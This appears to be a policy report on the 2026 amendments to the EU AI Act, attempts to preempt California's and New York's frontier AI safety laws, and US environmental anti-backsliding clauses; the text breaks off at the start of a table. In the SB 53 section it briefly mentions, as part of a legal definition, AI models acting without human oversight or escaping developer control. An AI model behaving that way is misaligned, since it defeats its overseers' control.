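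Parliament voted on the deal as a package, so a member who wanted both its new ban on AI-generated sexual images and the original start date had to accept the ban with the new date or reject both. Two right-wing groups proposed 14 amendments, and Parliament adopted none, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). The US Congress had used a similar method to cut the swaps push-out rule, putting the change in a bill that members did not want to defeat.

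### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to its own decision that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. The duties would start six months after that decision for the listed uses and twelve months after it for products. If the Commission never made the decision, they would start anyway, on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

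Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the two final dates, thereby choosing the longest delay the proposal allowed. If the Commission had found on October 1, 2026 that the standards were ready, its own proposal would have required hiring software to comply from April 1, 2027. The adopted text gives the makers of that software until December 2, 2027, however early the standards arrive.

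A fixed date gives companies certainty about when the law begins. The trigger would have left them unsure, and it would have let the Commission influence the timing, because the Commission writes some of the guidance itself. A fixed date is probably also harder to move, since changing it takes another law.

But a fixed date does nothing to get the standards finished. If they are still missing in late 2027, the Commission could make the same case for delay that it made in 2025. Lawmakers addressed this only in the preamble, where they told the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

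### What changed and what stayed

| Subject | Original act | Commission proposal | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | August 2, 2026 | Trigger, or December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 | Delayed 16 months |
| High-risk duties, products | August 2, 2027 | Trigger, or August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 | Delayed 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 | Delayed 4 months |
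| AI literacy of staff | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage companies | Companies take supporting measures, with no set level | Weakened |
| Public registration of systems that their makers classify as not high-risk | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information | Weakened |
| Definition of a safety component | Broad | No change | Narrower | Weakened |
| Fines for companies just above small-business size | Higher of two limits | Lower of two limits | Lower of two limits | Weakened |
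| AI-generated sexual images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No change | Two bans from December 2, 2026 | Strengthened |
| AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body | Narrower role | Wider role, with details to follow | Wider role, with powers set out in the act | Strengthened |
| Original bans, list of high-risk uses, duties for general-purpose models | In the act | Kept | Kept | Essentially untouched |

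Parliament and the Council scaled back several of the Commission's proposed cuts. They kept an AI literacy duty for companies, kept the registration requirement and gave companies a shorter extension for marking AI-generated content. But they also made two changes the Commission had not proposed: they narrowed the definition of a safety component and changed how the Act treats machinery.

The registration requirement covers systems that a company considers harmless even though they fall under a listed use, such as software that only checks job applications for missing documents. The company must enter such a system in a public database, but it no longer has to include a summary of its reasons or the countries where the system is available. Authorities can still demand the company's full assessment, but researchers and job applicants will find it harder to spot a wrong classification.

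The narrower definition of a safety component may matter less than it appears, because AI still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety. In an elevator, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger counts. Software that predicts demand to shorten waiting times is now excluded, unless a fault in it could set the elevator moving with its doors open.

The two new bans apply to anyone who sells or uses AI to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A company violates them if it builds a system for this purpose, or if its system can readily produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary image generator therefore needs these safeguards even if its maker never intended this use.

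The AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, including daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. It cannot enforce the high-risk duties until they take effect. The European Commission estimated that the wider role it proposed for the office would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The adopted text provides for "adequate resources" but gives no figure.

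The act's duties for general-purpose models matter most for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and lawmakers barely changed them. Makers of the most capable models must still test them for serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine these companies on August 2, 2026, as planned. It lost the power to give the companies' voluntary code of practice general validity across the EU, but lawmakers noted that such approval had little legal effect.

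### How a delay exempts some systems for good

When lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, they also enlarged the group of exempt systems. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, until their makers significantly change the design. The exemption will therefore also cover systems that enter the market during the extra sixteen months.

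According to the preamble to the European Union's regulation, the exemption applies to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. A company that lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling that model afterward without new certification, as long as its design stays the same.

Suppose two companies make software that ranks job applicants:

- On March 1, 2027, the first company releases its software. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale.
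- On December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties begin. The first company's software is already on the market, so it is exempt.
- On January 10, 2028, the second company releases a similar program and has to meet every duty.
- In 2029, the first company sells its unchanged software to 200 more employers. It still has no high-risk duties for this product, and neither do the employers.
- In 2031, the first company replaces the model that does the ranking. If this counts as a significant change, the duties finally apply, about four years after the release.

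Despite the exemption, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, a deadline that lawmakers did not change. The act's bans also apply to old systems.

How much protection people lose depends on how often designs change. Online software changes constantly, so its exemption may end soon, though its maker has a reason to call each update minor. A medical scanner or an elevator controller can stay on sale unchanged for many years.

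The amendment postponed the duties for products by one year but gave companies two more years to launch exempt products. The original Article 111(2) set the cutoff for the exemption at August 2, 2026 for all high-risk systems, a year before the duties for products were to start. The amended article ties the cutoff to the start of the duties, which for products is now August 2, 2028.

The lack of standards is a good reason to delay compliance past August 2026, but it doesn't justify excusing everything launched in the meantime from complying later. The act presumably had an exemption because redesigning a finished product is expensive, but companies launching a product in 2027 already know what the act will require. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties and left the cutoff at August 2, 2026. The first company would then have had until December 2, 2027 to bring its hiring software into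 compliance.

A clause that applied only when lawmakers repealed or rewrote a duty would not have prevented this loss, because the duties are still in the act. The clause would also have needed to cover changes to start dates and exemptions.

### The equal-replacement clause in Article 2(13)

The maker of an AI-based medical scanner has to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act, and the two overlap. The new Article 2(13), which was not in the Commission's proposal, lets the Commission limit an AI Act duty only if product law protects people at least as well and the act's overall level of protection does not fall.

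In the US case about telephone companies' data breaches, judges disagreed over whether to compare whole rules or individual duties. Article 2(13) requires both comparisons. If medical device law made manufacturers keep records as detailed as the logs required by the AI Act, the Commission could lift the logging duty for scanners. Stricter clinical trials under medical device law would not allow it to lift the duty to examine training data for bias, because the trials are not equivalent to that duty. The test of overall protection matters if several limitations, each acceptable alone, would together leave patients less safe.

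The wording is open to argument on two points. Product law must match the AI Act duty in protecting "health, safety or fundamental rights", and because of the "or", the Commission might try to treat a law that protects only physical safety as equivalent. The test of overall protection should prevent this, because the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The clause also does not specify what happens if lawmakers later weaken the product law. A limitation is allowed only "where and to the extent that" the product law gives equal protection, which suggests that the limitation would lapse. The Commission would have to write that condition into each delegated act to remove the doubt.

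The Commission has to adopt these delegated acts by August 2, 2027, a year before the product duties start. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. Either can block an act alone, but Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force would stay in force. Nobody outside the EU institutions has to confirm that the protection is equal. The EU's Court of Justice could annul a delegated act that failed either test. A member state could easily bring that case, but a patient would probably struggle to show a direct enough interest.

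The clause's best feature is that the AI Act duty continues to apply in full if the Commission misses the deadline or Parliament blocks its draft. Anyone who wants a duty removed must first get an equal replacement approved.

However, it applies only to AI in products, so it does not protect the rules on hiring or lending. It also restrains only the Commission, whereas the non-regression clauses in EU employment law restrain national governments. Parliament and the Council applied no equivalence test to the delays and exemptions they adopted in the same regulation.

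### Machinery, with no fallback

The AI Act divides regulated products into two lists. The act's high-risk duties apply directly to products on the first list, such as medical devices and elevators. For products on the second, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission has to take the act's requirements into account when it writes rules under each product's own law. The amendment moved machinery from the first list to the second on July 27, 2026.

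Some factory robots have an AI system that stops the arm when a worker comes too close. Under the original act, such a system would have had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2, 2027. Under the amendment, it will instead have to meet whatever AI requirements the Commission adds to the separate machinery regulation.

The requirements the Commission must add under Article 3 of the amendment have to reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent with" the AI Act, a looser test than the "equivalent or higher" protection in Article 2(13). The delegated acts must apply by August 2, 2028, the day the high-risk duties start for other products.

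Article 3 provides no fallback to protect workers if those acts come late. It does not bring back the AI Act's duties, so the robot's AI would have to meet only the general safety requirements of machinery law. Lawmakers did provide a fallback for manufacturers, who can follow the AI Act's standards if standards for AI in machinery are missing.

Lawmakers would also have trouble fixing requirements that came on time but were too weak. Parliament or the Council can object to a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period. But blocking a weak act may leave no AI requirements at all, so the veto is useful mainly as a threat. Under Article 2(13), by contrast, a veto keeps the original duty in place. The Court of Justice could rule that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act, but it could not write the requirements itself.

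Lawmakers could have closed this gap simply by keeping machinery on the first list until the new requirements applied. The AI Act's duties would then have stayed in place during any delay by the Commission.

Critics also doubt that machinery law can replace everything in the AI Act. *The AI Omnibus*, a response from AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of algorithms, argues that machinery law was designed for physical safety. AI in machines can also set the pace of work and monitor workers. Article 3 supports this concern, since it calls only for "health and safety requirements" and does not carry over employers' duty to inform workers before using a high-risk system. However, the AI Act separately lists systems that monitor workers or assign their tasks, so some of these uses may remain covered.

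In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the second list as well, as part of a revision of medical device law. Moving products to the second list also takes them out of the scope of Article 2(13), which covers only the first list.

### Whether protection fell

The European Commission said its proposal would cut burdens "without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights" and would not affect which AI systems the act regulates. Parliament and the Council then narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery, but kept a similar assurance in the preamble.

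AlgorithmWatch and the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) call the amendment a rollback. They published a joint analysis with seven other organizations, including Amnesty International. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) urged Parliament and the Council to reject the agreement, arguing that the delay would leave people exposed for longer to AI already used in workplaces, policing and public services. EDRi also warned that if lawmakers reopen new laws before they apply, powerful companies can treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

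Protection did not stay the same under the amendment, because the larger exemption in Article 111(2) means that some systems that would have had to comply may now never have to. The Commission's argument about timing is still reasonable. In August 2026 many companies would have had no standards to follow, and some countries might have had no authority to check compliance, so the duties would have protected people less than the text suggests.

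The amendment weakened the act, but it also banned fake intimate images and gave the AI Office new powers. Both additions could protect people well before December 2027. AlgorithmWatch and EDRi warn that a "headline ban" should not distract from the rest of the deal, but they give little weight to the AI Office's new powers, so their account is also incomplete. The additions do not make up for the delay, since a ban on fake intimate images does not help someone whom hiring software unfairly rejects.

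EDRi's warning about precedent is plausible, given that Colorado replaced its law in the same year, before it applied. Whether the warning comes true in the EU depends partly on what companies do as December 2, 2027 approaches, when they will again choose between preparing and lobbying for more time.

### Since the amendment

The two new bans took effect on December 2, 2026. The extra time for older systems to mark AI-generated content ended the same day. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected year for the whole act to be in effect.

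The Commission has also been preparing to use its new powers by drafting a regulation on how the AI Office will investigate AI systems. The Future of Life Institute commented on the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

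## Federal attempts to override California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California and New York have passed safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The main threat to these laws is preemption by Congress, which would make them unenforceable without changing their text. Every attempt since 2025 has failed or stalled. The early attempts offered the public no federal protections in place of the state rules. Two bills from the summer of 2026 would replace those rules with federal duties, some of them stricter than California's.

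### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenue over $500 million. Such a company must:

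- publish a safety plan explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow that plan
- publish a report on each new model when it releases the model, including the results of its risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- send the same office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
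- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for reporting catastrophic dangers.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

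Legislators had already softened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited the safety plan to large developers and required less of smaller ones in their model reports. The amendments also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

California's law holds each company to a safety plan the company writes itself, without setting a required level of safety. The state can fine a company that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, but it has little to enforce if the plan promises only a weak test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that nobody systematically checks compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. This is a serious weakness, and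 it means a federal replacement could be fairly weak and still match California's law.

### How New York rewrote its law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after lawmakers agreed to pass changes to it, a common practice in New York known as a chapter amendment. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that she signed "on the basis of this agreement". The state Senate passed the amendment on January 28, 2026 and the Assembly on March 11, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Hochul signed it on March 27, 98 days after she signed the original act.

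Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended New York law as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's. The most important provision removed was a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York could have used that ban to challenge the release itself, but now it can mainly challenge what a company disclosed and whether the company followed its own plan.

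New York lawmakers cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The amendments also changed which companies the act covers. The original act applied to models that passed the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended act uses California's test, which gives companies only the lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million. The original act would have fully covered a start-up that spent $300 million training a model but had almost no sales, while the amended act gives it only the lighter duties.

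New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the state also gained a new office that can write rules. MultiState notes that the final law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

Hochul and the legislature agreed on the changes before she signed the original text, so that text was closer to a bill that a governor had bargained down than to a law that failed to last. Someone counting only signed statutes would still record a rollback after fourteen weeks.

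### Preemption with nothing in return

Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws before either governor had signed a frontier AI bill. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). It would have blocked state protections without imposing any federal safety duties on frontier developers.

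Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language and hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Opponents of the swaps push-out rule had used a spending bill in a similar way in 2014. The Republican leaders could not get enough support, and Congress passed the defense bill in December without the new language.

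President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, six days before the defense bill's final passage. Because a president cannot displace state laws by order alone, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them. He also asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. That request faces an obvious legal obstacle, since a court ruled in the net neutrality litigation that the FCC could not block state rules in an area it had no authority to regulate. The order placed no safety duties on developers. It first led to court action in April 2026, when the Justice Department intervened against Colorado's AI Act. California's law remained in force.

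In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, recommending that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and not create a new federal body to regulate AI. The framework did not propose federal replacements for California's safety plans or incident reports. Congress has not passed a law based on it.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how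 people use AI and apply general laws, such as those on civil rights and product liability.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California and New York and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. That means Congress would write their main duties into federal law and displace the state versions.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal proposal so far but said Congress should not pass it as written, and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. On July 23 the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised bill that covers only frontier safety.

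| | California's SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full safety plans | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Safety plan | Public and binding | Public and binding; officials may set minimum standards | Public and binding; officials must set minimum standards |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
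| Whistleblowers | Safety staff | All employees and contractors | No provision |
| Audits | None | Every six months, by a licensed organization | Yearly; the largest developers also need a licensed organization to assess their safety |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, or up to $10 million for violating an emergency order |
| End date | None | Three years, except for whistleblower protection | None |

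On paper, the June draft matches or exceeds California's law on most of these points. Its audits matter most, because they would address the lack of verification in SB 53. Auditors would check whether a company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment, but California's law has no such test.

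Both federal bills also define an incident more broadly than California's law does. They would require a report if thieves copied a model's weights, even if nobody had yet been hurt, which California would not.

The June draft would also extend whistleblower protection to more people than California's law does. California protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, while the draft covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. The draft protects reports of violations of federal AI law and, by reference to the rules for government employees, reports of serious dangers to public safety. But it does not require an anonymous internal reporting channel, which California's large developers must provide.

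The draft is weaker in two places. Its main safety section would exempt frontier developers with less than $50 million in annual revenue, though California requires even these companies to publish model reports and report incidents. The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Neither would get an equal replacement, since Trahan's office says the draft would replace the first with disclosures by frontier developers only and the second with voluntary standards.

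### A gap at the start and a choice at the end

The June draft appears to leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. It gives no later start date for preemption, so the ban on state laws would presumably begin on the day of enactment. Developers would have a year from then to publish their federal safety plans and hire auditors, and officials would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports.

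If the president had signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California could no longer have enforced its safety plan requirements from that day, but the federal plans would not have been due until March 1, 2028. The federal duties would have ended on March 1, 2030, so three years of preemption would have included only two years of mandatory federal plans. Most companies would probably have left their existing plans on their websites in the first year, but no government could have fined them for ignoring those plans. The sponsors could have avoided this gap by starting preemption on the day the federal plans were due.

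After the three years, California and New York could enforce their laws again if they had not repealed them. The draft is therefore safer than permanent preemption, because state protection would return automatically if Congress did nothing. The federal whistleblower section would continue, but the plans, audits and incident reports would lapse along with the federal center that supervised them. Because the states could not pass new laws on AI development during the three years, in 2030 they would be enforcing rules they had written for 2025 models.

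A later Congress could also extend the preemption and let the safety duties and audits lapse, because each of the three has its own expiration clause. Trahan's office argues that the deadline would force Congress to "remain engaged". It would, but it would also give opponents of the federal duties a scheduled chance to bargain them away. A single clause ending preemption whenever the federal duties end would remove the option of renewing preemption alone.

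### The FRONTIER Act

The revised bill is stronger in several ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power neither California nor New York has. An initial order would last at most 45 days, and a final order at most 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Large developers would also have to report on the risks of their internal models about every three months. The June draft creates a channel for such reports but doesn't say how often companies must use it.

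The bill's preemption is narrower. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, and names the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets. The bill contains no whistleblower protections, but the summary does not list them among the preempted subjects, so California's would probably survive. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

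But the bill has no expiration date, so state law would not come back unless Congress acted. Several of its safeguards also depend on federal officials. The largest developers would not need a licensed organization to assess them until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients, so the duty would never begin if officials licensed none. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies the bill covers, but could not lower them, so they could only narrow its coverage. This is almost the opposite of an anti-backsliding duty, though better hardware and cheaper training may justify some increases.

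Both bills try to limit this dependence by letting state attorneys general receive companies' reports and sue over violations. Trahan's office says this keeps the federal government from being a "single point of failure". State enforcement would help if the Justice Department ignored violations, but not if Congress weakened the duties, because the states would then be enforcing the weakened version.

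### California's own test for a federal rule

SB 53 already contains a small equal-replacement clause. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a company may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the federal standards must be "substantially similar to, or more rigorous than" California's.

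To use this route, a company must tell the office. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law, even if the federal document was only voluntary guidance. If the federal standard stops meeting the test, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state's reporting duty applies again. EU lawmakers included the same protection against gaps in Article 2(13) of the AI Act but left it out for machinery.

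The incident rules in the FRONTIER Act would probably pass the test, since they have a shorter deadline and cover more incidents. Those in the June draft probably would too, at least for the companies they cover. But the test covers incident reports and leaves out safety plans, model reports and whistleblowers, so passing it would not settle whether either bill is an equal replacement for SB 53 as a whole.

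Preemption would also take away California's power to decide whether a federal rule is good enough. Under SB 53, a state office compares the state and federal rules and can later reverse its decision. Under either federal bill, Congress would in effect declare its own rule good enough, and the state office could not overrule it. Congress did something similar for small banks when it changed the Collins Amendment in 2018.

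### One national standard or many

One argument for a national standard is that a company usually trains a model once and releases it across the country, so one state's strict rules can affect what everyone gets. The June draft calls AI development a matter of "national economic significance and international competitiveness". Federal agencies also know more than any state about weapons and foreign cyberattacks. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center that supervises developers, compared with the $15 million it receives now.

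The complaint that state laws conflict is less convincing for frontier safety than for AI in general. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and a developer can satisfy both laws' reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The complaint would be stronger if many more states passed their own versions with different audits and definitions.

Supporters of state authority point out that the states acted when Congress did not. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a model for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the states as laboratories trying out different approaches. Some of the duties in the federal bills came from those experiments.

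Separate state laws also provide a backup if federal rules are repealed. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with one signature, but he could not repeal SB 53. If Congress replaced the state laws with one federal law, a single later vote could remove the protection nationwide. A federal minimum that let states set stricter rules would keep most of the backup but sacrifice some uniformity. Neither bill takes that approach for frontier safety.

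### After the midterms

Pressure on Congress grew in September 2026. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but might not move quickly. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) linked the debate to AI's rapid growth, warnings that it could threaten humanity's existence, and the cost of the electricity it uses. But according to the article, the only measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity bills. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

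In November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, which they will take in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

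Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the veto threat will favor light regulation. Preemption without federal duties is also less likely, because Democratic leaders have little reason to bring it to a vote. If a bill does pass before 2029, it will probably have to trade some preemption for some federal protection, as Obernolte and Trahan proposed. New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets, so both states' laws should be in force by then.

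## US environmental and energy laws that forbid weaker standards

Congress wrote four clauses that forbid weakening standards in 1987 and 1990, and all four are still in force. Two cover air pollution, one covers water pollution, and one stops the Energy Department from weakening efficiency standards for household appliances. Courts have enforced these clauses against agencies under both Republican and Democratic presidents. But the clauses bind only agencies and states, not Congress, which canceled three efficiency standards in 2025.

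### How each clause works

Section 193 of the Clean Air Act comes closest to an equal-replacement clause. It protects pollution controls from before November 15, 1990, in "nonattainment" areas, where the air fails a national standard. The U.S. Code's *General savings clause* lets officials modify such a control only if the change "insures equivalent or greater emission reductions of such air pollutant". For example, if a 1988 rule kept 400 tons of solvent fumes a year out of the air by making printing plants capture them, a state could replace it with a paint rule that cut the same fumes by at least 400 tons a year, but not with a rule that cut soot instead.

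If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxes a national air standard, Section 172(e) of the same act gives it 12 months to issue requirements for every area that had not met the old standard. The controls in those areas must be "not less stringent" than they were before the change.

Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act works through permits. A factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge into a river, and each permit lasts at most five years. The next one generally may not contain limits "less stringent than the comparable effluent limitations in the previous permit". Congress listed exceptions. Officials may loosen a limit if:

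- the plant has changed substantially
- new information would have justified a looser limit originally (revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count)
- the permit rested on a technical mistake or a misreading of the law
- events outside the operator's control leave no reasonable remedy
- the operator has one of several variances that the act allows
- the operator installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

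Even then, the new limit must satisfy current national guidelines and must not cause the river to violate its water quality standard.

The appliance provision, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), has no such list. The energy secretary "may not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a covered product or lowers its minimum efficiency. The provision came out of a 1987 compromise between manufacturers and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, as judges recounted in the Second Circuit case *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). Manufacturers got national standards in place of a "growing patchwork" of state ones, in exchange for a rule that the national standards could not be weakened.

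### The air-conditioner case

An air conditioner's efficiency rating is the cooling it delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. In 1987 Congress set the minimum for most central air conditioners at 10. The Energy Department was supposed to decide by January 1994 whether to raise it, but it did not publish the new minimum, 13, until January 22, 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. Manufacturers had five years to comply.

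On February 2 the department postponed the rule's effective date without asking for comments, and on April 20 it suspended that date indefinitely. In May 2002 it withdrew the new standard and adopted a minimum of 12, which would let a unit use about 8% more electricity for the same cooling. It also issued a definition under which the anti-backsliding provision would protect a standard only after the effective date had passed and the department had finished any reconsideration.

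NRDC, consumer groups and ten states sued and won in January 2004. The judges held that the provision protects a standard from the day the department publishes it. Congress had tied the department's deadlines to publication, and manufacturers needed to know which standard to design for. Under the department's definition, officials could have kept the provision from ever applying by repeatedly suspending or reconsidering each new standard. The judges added that the department would have lost even under its own definition, because it first postponed the rule without taking public comments, and wanting more time was not an emergency that excused this.

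The manufacturers' trade group was disappointed. According to Supply House Times' *Air conditioner standard set at 13 SEER*, it had argued that in too many states electricity savings would not cover the higher price, so people would keep old units running. The higher standard survived, and the Energy Information Administration's *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps* gives its compliance date as January 2006, the same month as in the original rule.

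### Which measures count as controls

The air-conditioner case depended on two numbers that were easy to compare. Section 172(e) is harder to apply because it protects "controls", which Congress did not define.

In 1997 EPA decided that its one-hour standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, did not protect public health, and it adopted a limit of 0.08 parts per million averaged over eight hours (D.C. Circuit 2009). In 2004 it issued a plan for retiring the old standard. EPA had not relaxed the standard, since the new one was stricter, but it accepted that the principle of section 172(e) applied. It would have been odd for Congress to forbid backsliding after a standard was loosened but allow it after one was tightened.

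EPA then argued that several of the old requirements were not controls and could lapse. The most important was new source review, which makes large new plants install strict pollution equipment and arrange emission cuts elsewhere. Some cities had a milder smog classification under the new standard, and fewer plants count as large in a milder class. A plant emitting 60 tons of smog-forming fumes a year would be subject to the review in a "severe" area, where the cutoff is 25 tons, but not in a "moderate" area, where it is 100 tons.

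The smog regulator for the Los Angeles region and environmental groups challenged the plan. In *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let EPA retire the old standard but ordered it to keep the measures meant to limit ozone. The Environmental Law Reporter's *South Coast Air Quality Management Dist. v. EPA* lists new source review, penalties, progress milestones and contingency plans among them.

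EPA took years to comply and did not finish its rule on contingency plans until May 2012. In 2010 it issued guidance on alternatives to the penalties that large polluters pay when a badly polluted area misses its deadline. An appeals court threw out the guidance in 2011, partly because EPA had again skipped public comments. EPA later approved a Los Angeles plan that counted public spending on pollution cuts in place of the penalties, and another appeals court upheld it in 2015. That was an equal replacement, but it moved the cost from polluters to taxpayers. Section 172(e) requires equally strict controls, but Congress did not specify who should pay for them.

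The same issue returned when EPA retired the 1997 standard in 2015, this time under President Obama. EPA wanted to release areas from its requirements if they had once failed the 1997 standard but met its successor. In February 2018 the D.C. Circuit ruled that many of these areas still had to check that new roads and transit plans would not undermine their clean-air plans. It also rejected a shortcut that let areas drop old controls without meeting all the statutory conditions. That November, EPA issued guidance letting the areas pass the transport check without a new regional emissions analysis, so for them the ruling mostly restored a procedure.

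### Why courts could enforce these clauses

| Clause | What officials compare | Baseline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
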